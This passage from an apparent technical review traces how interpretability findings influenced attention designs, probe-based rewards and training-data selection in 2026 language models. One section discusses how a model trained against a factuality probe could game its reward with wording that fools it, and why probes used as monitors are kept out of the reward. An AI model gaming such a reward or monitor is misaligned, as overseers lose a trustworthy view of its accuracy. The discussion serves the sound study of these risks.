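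Trained models also differ in how well they use their state. The researchers varied the state size of several designs and tested them on sequences of 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs. Within a design, a larger state almost always improved recall, but Mamba recalled much more than H3 or Hyena with the same number of bytes. The bound is therefore a minimum state size, and actual models may need far more.

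### Ranking designs with small tests

The 2024 study used multi-query recall to design a model called Based, which combines linear attention over the whole text with ordinary attention over a window of 64 tokens. Neither did well alone. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary of the whole text, but the researchers suspect it is too imprecise to link a key to the value right next to it. Window attention can make that link but cannot use anything outside the window. The researchers chose 64 tokens because an NVIDIA H100 multiplies 64 × 64 matrices in about the same time as 16 × 16 ones.

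The table compares models of about 1.3 billion weights. In the three recall tests, models extract facts from web pages (SWDE) and from documents of the US drug regulator (FDA), and answer questions about a passage (SQuAD).

| Model | Perplexity | SWDE | FDA | SQuAD | Tokens generated per millisecond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 7.26 | 41.97 | 73.23 | 36.19 | 0.99 |
| Based | 7.43 | 30.83 | 24.41 | 30.46 | 24.28 |
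| Mamba | 7.48 | 25.93 | 12.89 | 28.20 | 25.69 |

Based beats Mamba by an average of 6.2 points on the recall tests, but the transformer is another 22 points ahead. Their perplexities differ by only 3%, so the three models look nearly interchangeable by that measure, although the transformer answers the FDA questions three times as often as Based.

*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), by Michael Poli of the Hyena team and others, turns such tests into a general procedure. Small candidate models are scored on synthetic tasks such as recall and compression, and the promising designs are then trained at larger sizes. The scaling study covered more than 500 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The synthetic scores correlated with perplexity when each model had the best balance of size and training data for the compute used to train it, and the procedure tended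 to select hybrids. This is the best evidence that small tests can find good designs with little compute. But the study measured perplexity, which the Based results show is a poor guide to recall, and its models were far smaller than those companies now deploy.

### Three linear layers to one of attention

AI21 Labs trained models with different ratios of attention to Mamba layers to choose the ratio for its hybrid. According to *Jamba* (2024), models with 1.3 billion weights performed almost identically with one attention layer for every three Mamba layers and with one for every seven, and both beat models with only attention or only Mamba layers. The company could therefore use the ratio with less attention, which takes less compute.

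The researchers also looked for heads that behave like induction heads in the attention layers of a trained hybrid. Such heads would help explain why a few attention layers are enough, but the researchers did not use them to compare ratios.

Alibaba's Qwen models and Moonshot AI's Kimi models settled on three linear-recurrent layers for each attention layer. Both use versions of Gated DeltaNet, which stores keys and values in a matrix S and updates it as follows:

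e = v − α · Sᵀk

S_new = α · S + β · k eᵀ

Here k and v are the current token's key and value, and α and β are gates between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. The layer looks up what it has stored under k and writes only the difference between that and v. Suppose a text gives a meeting room as 4 and later corrects it to 7. Simple linear attention would add the two and return 11 for "room". With α = 0.9 and β = 1, Gated DeltaNet scales the stored 4 down to 3.6, then adds the difference of 3.4 to get 7.

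This uses the state better but doesn't remove its capacity limit. If each key has 128 numbers, a head can keep at most 128 keys fully separate. Beyond that, keys start to interfere with each other.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduce a linear layer in which each channel of the state has its own forgetting rate. They compared it only with other linear layers on multi-query recall and two other synthetic tests, using two-layer models and sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Their layer did better than Gated DeltaNet, while Mamba-2 failed all three tests. To choose the ratio of linear to full-attention layers, they trained versions of a larger model, with about 650 million active weights, and measured perplexity. The last column is the share of layers that need a cache.

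| Linear layers per attention layer | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity | Cache compared with full attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.45 | 5.77 | 100% |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 | 50% |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 | 25% |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 | 12.5% |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 | 6.25% |

Validation perplexity varies by less than 1% between ratios of one and seven linear layers per attention layer, so compute mattered at least as much as quality in choosing the ratio. The team rejected 1:1 because it took more compute to run, and 7:1 because its validation perplexity was slightly higher. The models trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, too short to show how well each ratio recalls facts from a long document. This is a serious gap because the team said it kept attention layers to make up for linear layers' weakness at long-context retrieval. In hybrids generally, adding attention layers changes perplexity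 little but improves recall considerably.

The full Kimi Linear model has 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active for each token. Its designers report that it beat full attention on all the tasks they tested, needed up to 75% less cache and generated text up to six times faster at a million tokens. These results support 3:1 as a good ratio but don't show that it is the best, since the comparison was with full attention, not with other ratios.

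Kimi K3 uses the same ratio at 2.8 trillion weights. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than its predecessor, Kimi K2, but attributes the gain to the linear layers together with attention residuals, a sparser mixture of experts and changes to the training and data. The figure doesn't show how much the ratio contributed.

Qwen has published less evidence on this point. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* presents hybrid attention as a way to make training and inference more efficient on long texts. The model uses the 3:1 ratio, and later Qwen models have kept it. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* says that one attention layer in four balances efficiency and quality well, and that regular full attention matters most for long texts. Its main comparison of architectures keeps the ratio fixed and changes the other three layers. Gated DeltaNet beat full attention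 on eight of nine tests, but the tests cover knowledge, reasoning, maths, languages and code, not long-document recall.

Late in training, Qwen also replaced the remaining full-attention layers with a sparse version that scores small blocks of earlier tokens and attends only to the highest-scoring blocks. At a million tokens, this made the attention computation 7.6 times faster when processing a prompt and 4.9 times faster when generating. Hybrid models can therefore reduce attention computation by limiting how many tokens each attention layer attends to, as well as by using fewer attention layers.

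The 3:1 ratio has spread to designs without recurrent layers. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with three layers that read summaries of distant text for each full-attention layer. Different kinds of layers should need different amounts of full attention alongside them, so designers may be reusing 3:1 partly out of convention.

### Choosing which layers keep attention

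A developer who converts a finished transformer must also decide which attention layers to keep. There are about 10.5 million ways to choose 8 of 32 layers, far too many to test. In *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) choose them with a method much like DuoAttention's, applied to layers instead of heads. They first train a linear replacement for every attention layer to imitate its output. They then give each layer a gate that mixes the original with its replacement, and train the gates on hidden passkeys, as in DuoAttention. They keep attention in the layers with the highest gate values and fine-tune the resulting model.

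Because the gates change together, the method can account for layers that compensate for each other. It needs about 20 million tokens to choose the layers, compared with 234 million to 50 billion for earlier methods. The developer decides in advance how many attention layers to keep.

### Going back to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese company, used seven linear layers for each attention layer in its MiniMax-01 model of January 2025, but went back to attention in every layer with M2 that October. The company said its hybrids had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, but larger versions were clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. It also found the software for linear attention less mature. That same October, the Kimi team published its claim to have beaten full attention, so the two companies disagreed about whether the approach was ready. Their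 linear layers and ratios differed, so neither result settles whether the other's design works.

Tan and colleagues surveyed 59 model releases from 14 families up to September 2026 and found growing use of hybrids, but no agreement on a single design. They compared 11 strong open models but did not attribute a model's quality to its type of attention, because the models differ in too many other ways.

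MiniMax's experience shows the risk of relying on small tests, and Qwen's engineers had a similar experience. When they removed position information from the attention layers, it made little difference during pretraining, but after the later training that turns a model into an assistant, the model much more often failed to stop writing. Neither recall tests nor pretraining perplexity would have predicted this. Qwen kept the position information, while the Kimi team removed it from Kimi Linear's attention layers and reports better results on long texts.

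Synthetic recall tests are more reliable for ruling designs out than for confirming that they work. A layer that can't recall a few dozen pairs will probably struggle with names and numbers in real documents, but one that passes may still fail at scale, as H3 and Hyena did after passing the single-query test.

### Grading the hybrids

Multi-query recall tests a model's outputs, so it isn't an interpretability finding. *Zoology* cites the work on induction heads as a reason to care about recall, but it also traces the task to associative memories from 1969. Stated inspiration is therefore a fair grade for *Zoology* and for Based, whose designers used the same test during development. In the 2024 design procedure, "mechanistic" refers to tasks that probe particular abilities, and the scores also come from outputs alone.

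Jamba's attention ratio came from training runs, and the induction-like heads found in the model explained it only later. Kimi's ratio came from perplexity and compute, so both were chosen independently of interpretability findings. Qwen's documents justify its ratio by efficiency and quality and cite no finding about induction heads. Lan and colleagues come closest to using interpretability directly, because their method measures which layers of a trained transformer need full attention for retrieval and uses the result to build the hybrid.

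## Using internal measurements to guide training

Developers normally judge their choice of loss, training texts and text order by the model's outputs, such as its perplexity or test scores. A few teams have used measurements from inside the model instead. An early case was TinyBERT, which learned to copy its teacher's attention. Later work has used internal measurements to change the loss, the reward or the training data.

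### Holding back an attention pattern

Clark and colleagues found that some of BERT's heads attend to grammatically related words. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) investigated whether a model needs this syntactic attention to learn grammar. They trained BERT models from scratch and tracked how often the heads' strongest attention pointed to a grammatically related word. This rate jumped and the loss fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

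The researchers then added a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ γ(x, y)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three training runs. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the correct sentence.

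| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar score, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar score, 300,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Models that never developed syntactic attention were worse at grammar. Because the researchers intervened during training, this is stronger evidence that syntactic attention helps with grammar than ablating a finished model would be. But penalizing syntactic attention briefly at the start of training helped slightly. Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention competes with another strategy, which uses more distant context, and that the brief penalty gives the model time to learn that strategy too.

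The gain is small and temporary. A loss of 1.75 instead of 1.77 means about 2% lower perplexity, and the researchers picked 3,000 steps because it gave the best loss at that same checkpoint. The advantage was gone by 300,000 steps, so the penalty sped up early training without producing a better final model. Timing also matters a lot, as models did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty around step 6,000, midway through learning the other strategy.

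### Rewards read from activations

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring function rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works well for maths and code, where software can check the result. Checking a long factual answer is expensive because a person or a strong model has to search the web for every claim.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire replaced most of this checking with probes. They used Google's Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights.

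1. Have Gemma write long answers to factual questions, and have a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, mark each claim as supported or false using web search.
2. Train probes on Gemma's activations to find the claims and predict Gemini's verdicts.
3. When a probe flags a claim, ask the model to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Train two more probes to predict whether Gemini would accept the retraction or the correction.
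5. Use those predictions as the reward, multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance that the original Gemma gives in text.

The researchers estimate that computing rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and that using Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Training alone accounts for only 10 percentage points of this reduction, measured when the trained model simply answered questions. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which led it to write the rest of the answer more carefully. The last 13 came from the corrections themselves. For each flagged claim, the system generated 32 candidate corrections and used the probes to pick the best. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the untrained model reduced false claims by about as much as the trained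 model did without inserting corrections (31%).

The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't improve by saying less. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other tests changed by a point or less.

All these figures come from Goodfire, which used Gemini as the judge. Gemini also labelled the probes' training data, so if it wrongly accepts some kind of claim, the probes learn the same mistake and the evaluation doesn't catch it. The researchers checked samples by hand, but using a different judge would be a better test.

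They also compared the probes with having Gemma rate its own corrections from 1 to 10 in text, which uses no internal measurements. Using the probes to choose among 256 finished candidates gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher. This comparison did not cover training.

### Satisfying the probe without the behaviour

A probe measures factuality imperfectly, and reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that raises the reward, so a model could get a higher reward without becoming more accurate. It could change its activations so that the probe gives a different reading, or it could learn wording that scores well, such as false corrections that sound precise.

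Prasad and colleagues compute the reward on a frozen copy of the original Gemma that reads the trained model's text, so the trained model can't game the reward just by changing its own activations. It could still write text that games the reward, although the legibility and relevance scores should penalize unnatural text.

If the model were gaming the probe, the reward would keep rising while an independent judge saw no improvement. In the Goodfire experiment, the success rates Gemini measured rose during training, with most of the gain in the first 300 steps. Choosing among candidates with the trained model's activations also worked as well as using the frozen copy's, which suggests that training had not distorted the activations the probes read. But training lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers acknowledge that further optimization might change this.

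Training a model against a probe could make the probe useless as a monitor, so Goodfire kept the probes that detect false claims out of the reward. In the trained model's answers, 85% of the claims these probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), from Alibaba, avoids part of the problem. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, here 50 or 100 out of at least 32,000. Each direction is called a feature, and some match a recognizable concept. The team found features linked to endless repetition and amplified them to make the model repeat itself. This gave reinforcement learning enough bad examples of a fault that rarely appears in ordinary samples. The features are used only to help produce examples, so training doesn't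 reward the model for satisfying a probe.

The team's other method adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that suppresses features for a particular language, to stop the model from switching to Chinese in the middle of an English answer. The model could learn to write Chinese without activating those features, but this would be easy to detect by counting Chinese characters in its answers.

### Choosing training data by internal features

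Internal features can also help choose training examples. In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to select and order maths problems for reinforcement learning, starting from about 103,000. They ran a small model on the problems and calculated how training on each one would change the model's features. They kept problems with a strong effect, dropped those that mostly duplicated a stronger one, and added back those the small model always failed. They then grouped the remaining 43% by the features the problems activate, ordered each group from easy to hard, and filled each training batch mostly from one group.

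The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests for Qwen models of two sizes, compared with some of the rival methods.

| What guides the choice or order of problems | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 49.5% | 60.0% |
| Difficulty labels supplied with the problems | 50.6% | 60.7% |
| The model's success rate on the problems | 50.1% | 60.3% |
| The model's raw hidden states | 49.5% | 61.4% |
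| Sparse-autoencoder features | 52.6% | 61.9% |

The smaller model also needed 42% fewer training steps to reach a given accuracy. Computing the features for all the problems took about an hour on one GPU, but the method also needs answers from the small model and difficulty labels for 3,000 problems.

The gains are less solid than they look. More than a third of the smaller model's improvement comes from one competition test, where its score rose from 30.0% to 36.7%, or two more problems out of 30. For the larger model, sparse-autoencoder features beat raw hidden states by only half a percentage point. The clearest evidence for the features is an ablation on the smaller model that replaced them with raw hidden states and kept the rest of the method. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 50.8% with selection alone and from 52.5% to 50.3% with ordering and batching alone.

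Results are more mixed for instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, ranked features by how strongly and consistently a dataset activates them, then selected the 100 examples that best express the top-ranked features. They compared this method with random selection and two methods that use no internal features. GRAPE favors examples close to what the model would already write, and S2L favors examples that are hard for a small model to learn.

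With a Qwen model, feature selection won 13.66% of comparisons against a reference model's answers, compared with 12.00% for random selection, 14.77% for S2L and 15.60% for GRAPE. With a Llama model, feature selection had the highest win rate, but it was only 0.95%, or about three answers out of 300. On standard benchmarks, the same Llama model scored slightly higher with random examples (24.13) than with feature selection (23.70). The four top-ranked features were the same for both datasets, so the ranking may pick out features common to most instruction data instead of those that make a dataset useful.

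A probe can also filter data with less compute. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 paper on probes as judges, compared ways to filter the fine-tuning data for a Llama 2 model. Filtering with a probe worked about as well as filtering with DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, and both beat random selection.

### Screening data for unwanted traits

Other teams use internal signals to keep unwanted traits out of a model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in the residual stream that correspond to traits such as flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how software can extract such a vector automatically from a written description of the trait. Developers can use the vector to screen training data, or add it to the activations during fine-tuning. If the data would push the model towards flattery, adding the vector already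 supplies that shift, so training puts little pressure on the weights to change in that direction. Removing the vector afterwards should then restore the model's original character.

*DataShield* (2026) screens ordinary fine-tuning data in a similar way, with a direction for compliance. It scores each example by

(average activation over the response − activation at the end of the prompt) · compliance direction

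Fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made it much easier to get harmful answers from them, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples did not reduce their safety.

Rathi and Radford (2026) applied the idea to pretraining in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used sparse autoencoders to label medical tokens, trained a lightweight classifier on the labels, and excluded the tokens it flagged when training models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Its scores in other subjects didn't noticeably drop. The goal was to remove a capability, so this shows that internal features can guide pretraining but not that they make a model better.

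### Training only the parts that matter

Fine-tuning usually updates every weight or adds small trainable matrices throughout the model, as QLoRA does. If researchers can locate the attention heads or neurons that handle a task, developers could train only those and freeze the rest. That would save memory and might do less damage to the model's other abilities. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, treats this targeted optimization as one of three ways to act on a finding about a model's internals.

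A fair test would compare training the located parts with training the same number of randomly chosen ones, and with training added matrices of the same size. Without the random baseline, a good result might mean only that fine-tuning needs few weights. The located parts may also be the wrong ones to train, as a failed attempt to train only a model's super weights showed.

### Models built to be readable

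All these methods try to interpret an ordinary network. Researchers can also constrain a network during training to make it easier to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists methods that make features, weights or attention sparse, so that each computation involves fewer parts.

These constraints usually reduce performance because they rule out solutions that spread a computation over many weights. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers with most of their weights set to zero and found that greater sparsity made the circuits simpler but the models less capable. Because the zeros are scattered, they also save no compute on ordinary chips. Such models may be useful for research, but they don't make language models better or more efficient. Gated attention is a partial exception, since it makes explicit when a head is off and also improves the model.

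### Grades and scale

Little of this work documents how companies train their leading models. Goodfire's model had 12 billion weights, and the other experiments with reported gains used models with 8 billion or fewer. *Qwen-Scope* comes from a leading developer, but it presents its training methods as applications of a research tool, not as an account of how Alibaba trained its released models. Companies may use such methods without publishing them. Zhang and colleagues, who favour improving models from the inside, say progress so far has come mostly from larger models, more data and more compute.

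Most of these cases are direct uses of interpretability, because the methods require access to the model's internals. Chen's penalty acts on an attention pattern that earlier researchers had found, but its benefit disappeared with longer training. Goodfire's reward relies on earlier findings that activations track whether a claim is true, and it has the clearest cost advantage. However, most of the reduction in false claims came from using the probes while the model was answering.

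The data-selection methods depend on sparse autoencoders as a tool more than on any particular finding. Jing's method groups problems by the features they share and would work equally well if nobody knew what those features meant. It is a direct use in the broad sense, and its gain is modest and so far limited to maths. Swift and Psounis's method is also a direct use, but it does not consistently outperform methods that ignore the model's internal features.

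## How much current model engineering draws on these findings

Papers that claim an influence are a poor sample for judging how widely these findings are used, because researchers rarely write papers to say that a finding played no part. A list of models compiled for another purpose is fairer. Tan and colleagues describe the attention designs of eleven models with published weights that ranked near the top of a general performance index on 22 September 2026. The table shows which of these models have features from the earlier sections. The last column marks only models with linear-recurrent layers, although Tan and colleagues also call a mix of windowed and full attention a hybrid.

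| Model | Weights (active per token) | Gate or sink parameter | Linear-recurrent layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Output gate | 69 of 93 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | Output gate | 3 in every 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion (all) | Output gate | 48 of 64 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion (6 billion) | Unclear | 36 of 48 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion (18 billion) | None listed | 34 of 45 |
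| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Learned sink | None |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.02 trillion (42 billion) | Probably a sink bias | None |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion (16 billion) | Unclear | None |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion (40 billion) | None listed | None |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion (23 billion) | None listed | None |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion (23 billion) | None | None |

Two entries rest on indirect evidence. Fu and colleagues report the learned sink in DeepSeek-V4. For details of MiMo-V2.6's text model, Xiaomi refers readers to its report on MiMo-V2-Flash, which has a sink bias. If we accept this evidence, seven of the eleven models have at least one of the features, three have none, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is unclear.

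A model's use of a feature doesn't show that the feature came from interpretability research. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* traces the model's linear layers to 2021 work that treats linear attention as a memory with quickly changing weights, and to the delta rule that a 2024 paper added. That line of research concerns recurrent memory and does not include induction heads. The gate came from a search over more than 30 variants.

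### Releases up to late November

Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* has a card listing the main design choices of each notable open model. The counts below come from its 2026 cards, which run to 23 November.

| Released in 2026 | Models | Gated attention | Linear-recurrent layers | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to June | 45 | 5 | 8 | 35 |
| July to September | 25 | 13 | 11 | 8 |
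| October to 23 November | 23 | 13 | 5 | 9 |

The share of releases using gated attention rose from one in nine to more than half within the year. Recent adopters include Meta, Tencent and NVIDIA. Linear-recurrent layers were most common in the summer and then became rarer again. Only one model card, for a coding model from the company Recursive, mentions learned attention sinks. The cards for Mistral's trillion-weight model, GLM-5.4 and the successor to MiniMax-M3 list neither gated attention nor linear-recurrent layers, and all three models rely on sparse attention.

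These counts are rough because one person chose the models, a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3.8-27B counts as much as a new design, and the model cards are incomplete. For example, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) mentions gated attention in Step 3.5 Flash, but the model's card doesn't list it. But such omissions would have to be very common in the first half of the year to explain the change.

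The reasons for adopting a gate vary. For Trinity Large, a model from the start-up Arcee AI, Raschka gives three benefits: weaker attention sinks, better results on long sequences and more stable training. He describes the gate in Qwen3-Next, along with two smaller changes, as essentially a stability measure. The gate doesn't save computation because, as Tan and colleagues point out, the model computes all the attention scores before the gate discards the result.

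### Where the larger savings came from

Ten of the eleven models are mixtures of experts. Kimi K3 uses 3.7% of its weights for each token, so it needs roughly that share of the feed-forward and attention arithmetic that its full size would suggest. Mixtures of experts are older than the transformer and did not come from studies of trained language models.

The key-value cache has shrunk even more. The seven-billion-weight model in the first section stores 512 KiB per token. Raschka lists 120 KiB for MiniMax-M3, 27 KiB for Kimi K3 and 3.125 KiB for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, not counting a small fixed-size part of the cache. The cache for a 100,000-token text would take 52 GB in the old model and about 0.3 GB in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has some 80 times as many weights. DuoAttention, the best documented method built on retrieval heads, reduces a cache to about a quarter of its original size.

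DeepSeek's saving comes from several steps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that merges the keys and values of every few neighbouring tokens into one entry, using learned weights. A small scoring module then picks the entries most relevant to the current token, and ordinary attention runs only over those. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), some layers also reuse an earlier layer's entries or selection. Tan and colleagues explain this line of work, from grouped queries to sparse attention, by the computation and memory that attention requires. H2O's measurement that a few tokens get most of the attention would be a natural argument for sparse selection, but an engineer can arrive at the same idea just by trying to reduce computation and memory.

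The training reports support the same conclusion. Xiaomi kept the attention design of MiMo-V2.6-Pro fixed and spent about $2.6 million on reinforcement learning, which raised the model's score on a coding test from 58.4 to 72.6. Before that stage, it replaced the standard optimizer, AdamW, with a variant of Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole and works better with very large batches. The variant also controls the size of each matrix's rows, because the weights otherwise drift during training. Under the broad definition, even that drift would count as an interpretability finding.

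*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) does describe engineers looking inside a model and acting on what they saw. They plotted its attention patterns and found many heads attending to the first token, even though nothing forced the sparse selection to include it. They then tried a learned sink like the one in gpt-oss. In some heads the new sink took over most of the idle attention, and in others the first token kept it. Perplexity did not improve clearly or consistently, so they left the sink out. Xiaomi's gains from the same parameter came in a model with short windows, whereas MiniMax's heads could still reach the first token.

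### The cases and their grades

The table lists the main cases with their grades. "None known" in the last column means no documented use in a leading open model.

| Finding | Method | Grade | Use in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads put idle attention on the first tokens | StreamingLLM | Direct use | Optional add-on, with shrinking support |
| A few heads fetch distant facts | RazorAttention, DuoAttention | Direct use | None known |
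| A few tokens get most of the attention | H2O, SnapKV | Direct use, broad sense | Baselines in research |
| Outliers sit in fixed dimensions | LLM.int8(), SmoothQuant, AWQ | Direct use | AWQ common for finished models |
| The same | QuaRot, SpinQuant | Stated inspiration | None known |
| Idle heads produce outliers | *Quantizable Transformers* | Direct use | Gates are common, but Qwen reached them separately |
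| Some layers barely change the residual stream | ShortGPT | Direct use | NVIDIA prunes, mostly by other scores |
| Translation heads have distinct roles | Head pruning by Voita and colleagues | Later explanation | None known |
| Predictions often settle before the last layer | CALM, LayerSkip | Stated inspiration | Small draft modules do this job instead |
| Later layers add facts | DoLa | Direct use | None known |
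| BERT's attention follows grammar | TinyBERT | Stated inspiration | None known |
| Image models compute in background patches | Registers | Direct use | Xiaomi's image encoder has a related sink |
| Heads need somewhere to put idle attention | Sink bias in gpt-oss | Stated inspiration at most | MiMo models and a few others |
| Sinks work as an off switch | Gated attention (Qwen) | Later explanation | More than half of recent open releases |
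| Induction heads copy earlier text | H3, Hyena | Stated inspiration | None known |
| The same | Mamba | Stated inspiration | Its successor, in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 |
| None needed | Three linear layers per attention layer | Independent arrival | Kimi, Qwen, GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Each layer's share of the stream shrinks | Attention residuals | Independent arrival | Kimi K3 |
| Activations reflect truth or topic | Probe rewards, data selection | Direct use | Experiments with up to 12 billion weights |

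Most direct uses of these findings are methods applied to finished models, and none is part of the attention design of the eleven models. The attention features those models do use have weaker grades. Developers are also using training to do what the earlier methods did afterward. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6 to tolerate 4-bit weights, which leaves AWQ less error to correct, and Raschka's card for the successor to MiniMax-M3 mentions similar training.

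Research on the direct uses continues. Tan and colleagues describe HydraHead, which extends DuoAttention's split by making the non-retrieval heads linear-recurrent, with about seven of them for every full-attention head. LightTransfer does something similar with whole layers, finding "lazy" layers that depend little on distant text and giving them a short attention window.

### The dispute over H3 and Mamba

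Some interpretability researchers want to make AI safer and worry about accidentally speeding up its development. They argued about this risk in 2023, after H3's designers credited the work on induction heads. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, was not alarmed. He said other teams had credited interpretability before, but none of those advances had reached the best models or kept working at larger scale. He expected this to continue, since almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks loses to training a larger one. His exceptions were attention, residual connections, position information and normalization. He also acknowledged that so few ideas succeed that each failure is weak evidence, and that a single success could matter a great deal.

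Neel Nanda agreed that interpretability was still far from dangerous in this way, and thought barriers to publishing would do more harm. Critics answered that any insight into how models work can help make them either stronger or safer, and that far more people work on making them stronger.

Mamba partly changed Chan's mind. He called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete effects on capabilities, and said that his and Nanda's earlier claim, that such advances would hardly ever improve leading models, now looked substantially weaker. He still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, because testing models on toy tasks was an old practice and Mamba's designers hadn't used the measurements from the induction-head study. Others were more sceptical. They objected that "inspired by" doesn't show how much the circuit work contributed, and that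 state-space models could have developed in the same way without it. They thought that if interpretability had helped engineers, it was through much simpler studies of internals that made models faster to run, such as the one on attention sinks.

The 2026 evidence goes against Chan's first position. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights, uses 48 layers of Mamba-2 alongside 12 attention layers. A design whose developers credit induction heads has therefore survived scaling, though in a reduced role. H3 and Hyena fit his prediction better, since neither appears on any of Raschka's 93 cards for 2026.

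Chan's doubts about how much credit interpretability deserves hold up. Mamba's central change came from the gates of recurrent networks, and the linear layers in Kimi K3 and the Qwen models come from a separate line of work. The tests have stayed useful longer than the layers they helped to design. The Kimi team still checked its new linear layer on a harder version of H3's recall test. The test is a useful contribution, though a team without it would probably have noticed weak recall on long documents anyway, later and at greater expense.

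The sceptics were right about inference in 2023 and 2024. Outlier features are the strongest case in the table, because the methods depended on the finding, produced large gains and were widely adopted. The claim is weaker for 2026, when the big reductions in memory come from caches that developers compress by design. Attention sinks have become more relevant to training new models than to running old ones, which neither side predicted.

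The gains from interpretability have been modest so far, which supports Nanda's view of the risk at the time. But they are weak evidence of what a much deeper understanding of these models would make possible, so the worry about safety remains unsettled.

### What citations and closed models hide

Chan's claim was about the best models, and the eleven are only the best open ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the attention designs of their flagship models. The gpt-oss models show that OpenAI's engineers knew of the sink bias in 2025, but they don't show whether GPT-6 Astra has one. The lack of information about Anthropic's models is particularly awkward because its own researchers did the induction-head study. If interpretability has improved any leading model, it could well be one of Anthropic's, and outsiders couldn't tell. Even among open releases, Tan and colleagues couldn't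 classify one of their 59 records because its developer didn't disclose the attention design.

Secondary accounts tend to overstate the influence of interpretability findings. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, correctly credits the gate in Qwen3.5 to a paper by Qiu and colleagues but presents it as a fix for attention sinks. Those researchers examined the sinks only after choosing the gate, so a reader of the guide would wrongly count the gate as a direct use of interpretability findings.

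A broad definition of interpretability has the same effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the field's history back to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions simple networks can compute. By that definition, the copying tests for recurrent networks would also count as interpretability, and more of Mamba's design would be credited to the field only because the definition is broader.

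Citations can also hide influence. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* calls its learned sink "GPT-OSS-style", and Xiaomi says that its bias follows gpt-oss. Both credit a model and leave out the research on sinks behind it. Researchers often stop citing ideas that everyone in their field knows.

Developers also rarely publish the measurements that would show whether a feature works for the reason given. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, the Kimi K3 report contains benchmark scores but no measurements of attention sinks. No developer has released a trillion-weight model both with and without a gate, and the cost makes it unlikely that one will. Negative results like MiniMax's are probably underreported, because a team that tries an idea from interpretability and drops it has little reason to write it up.
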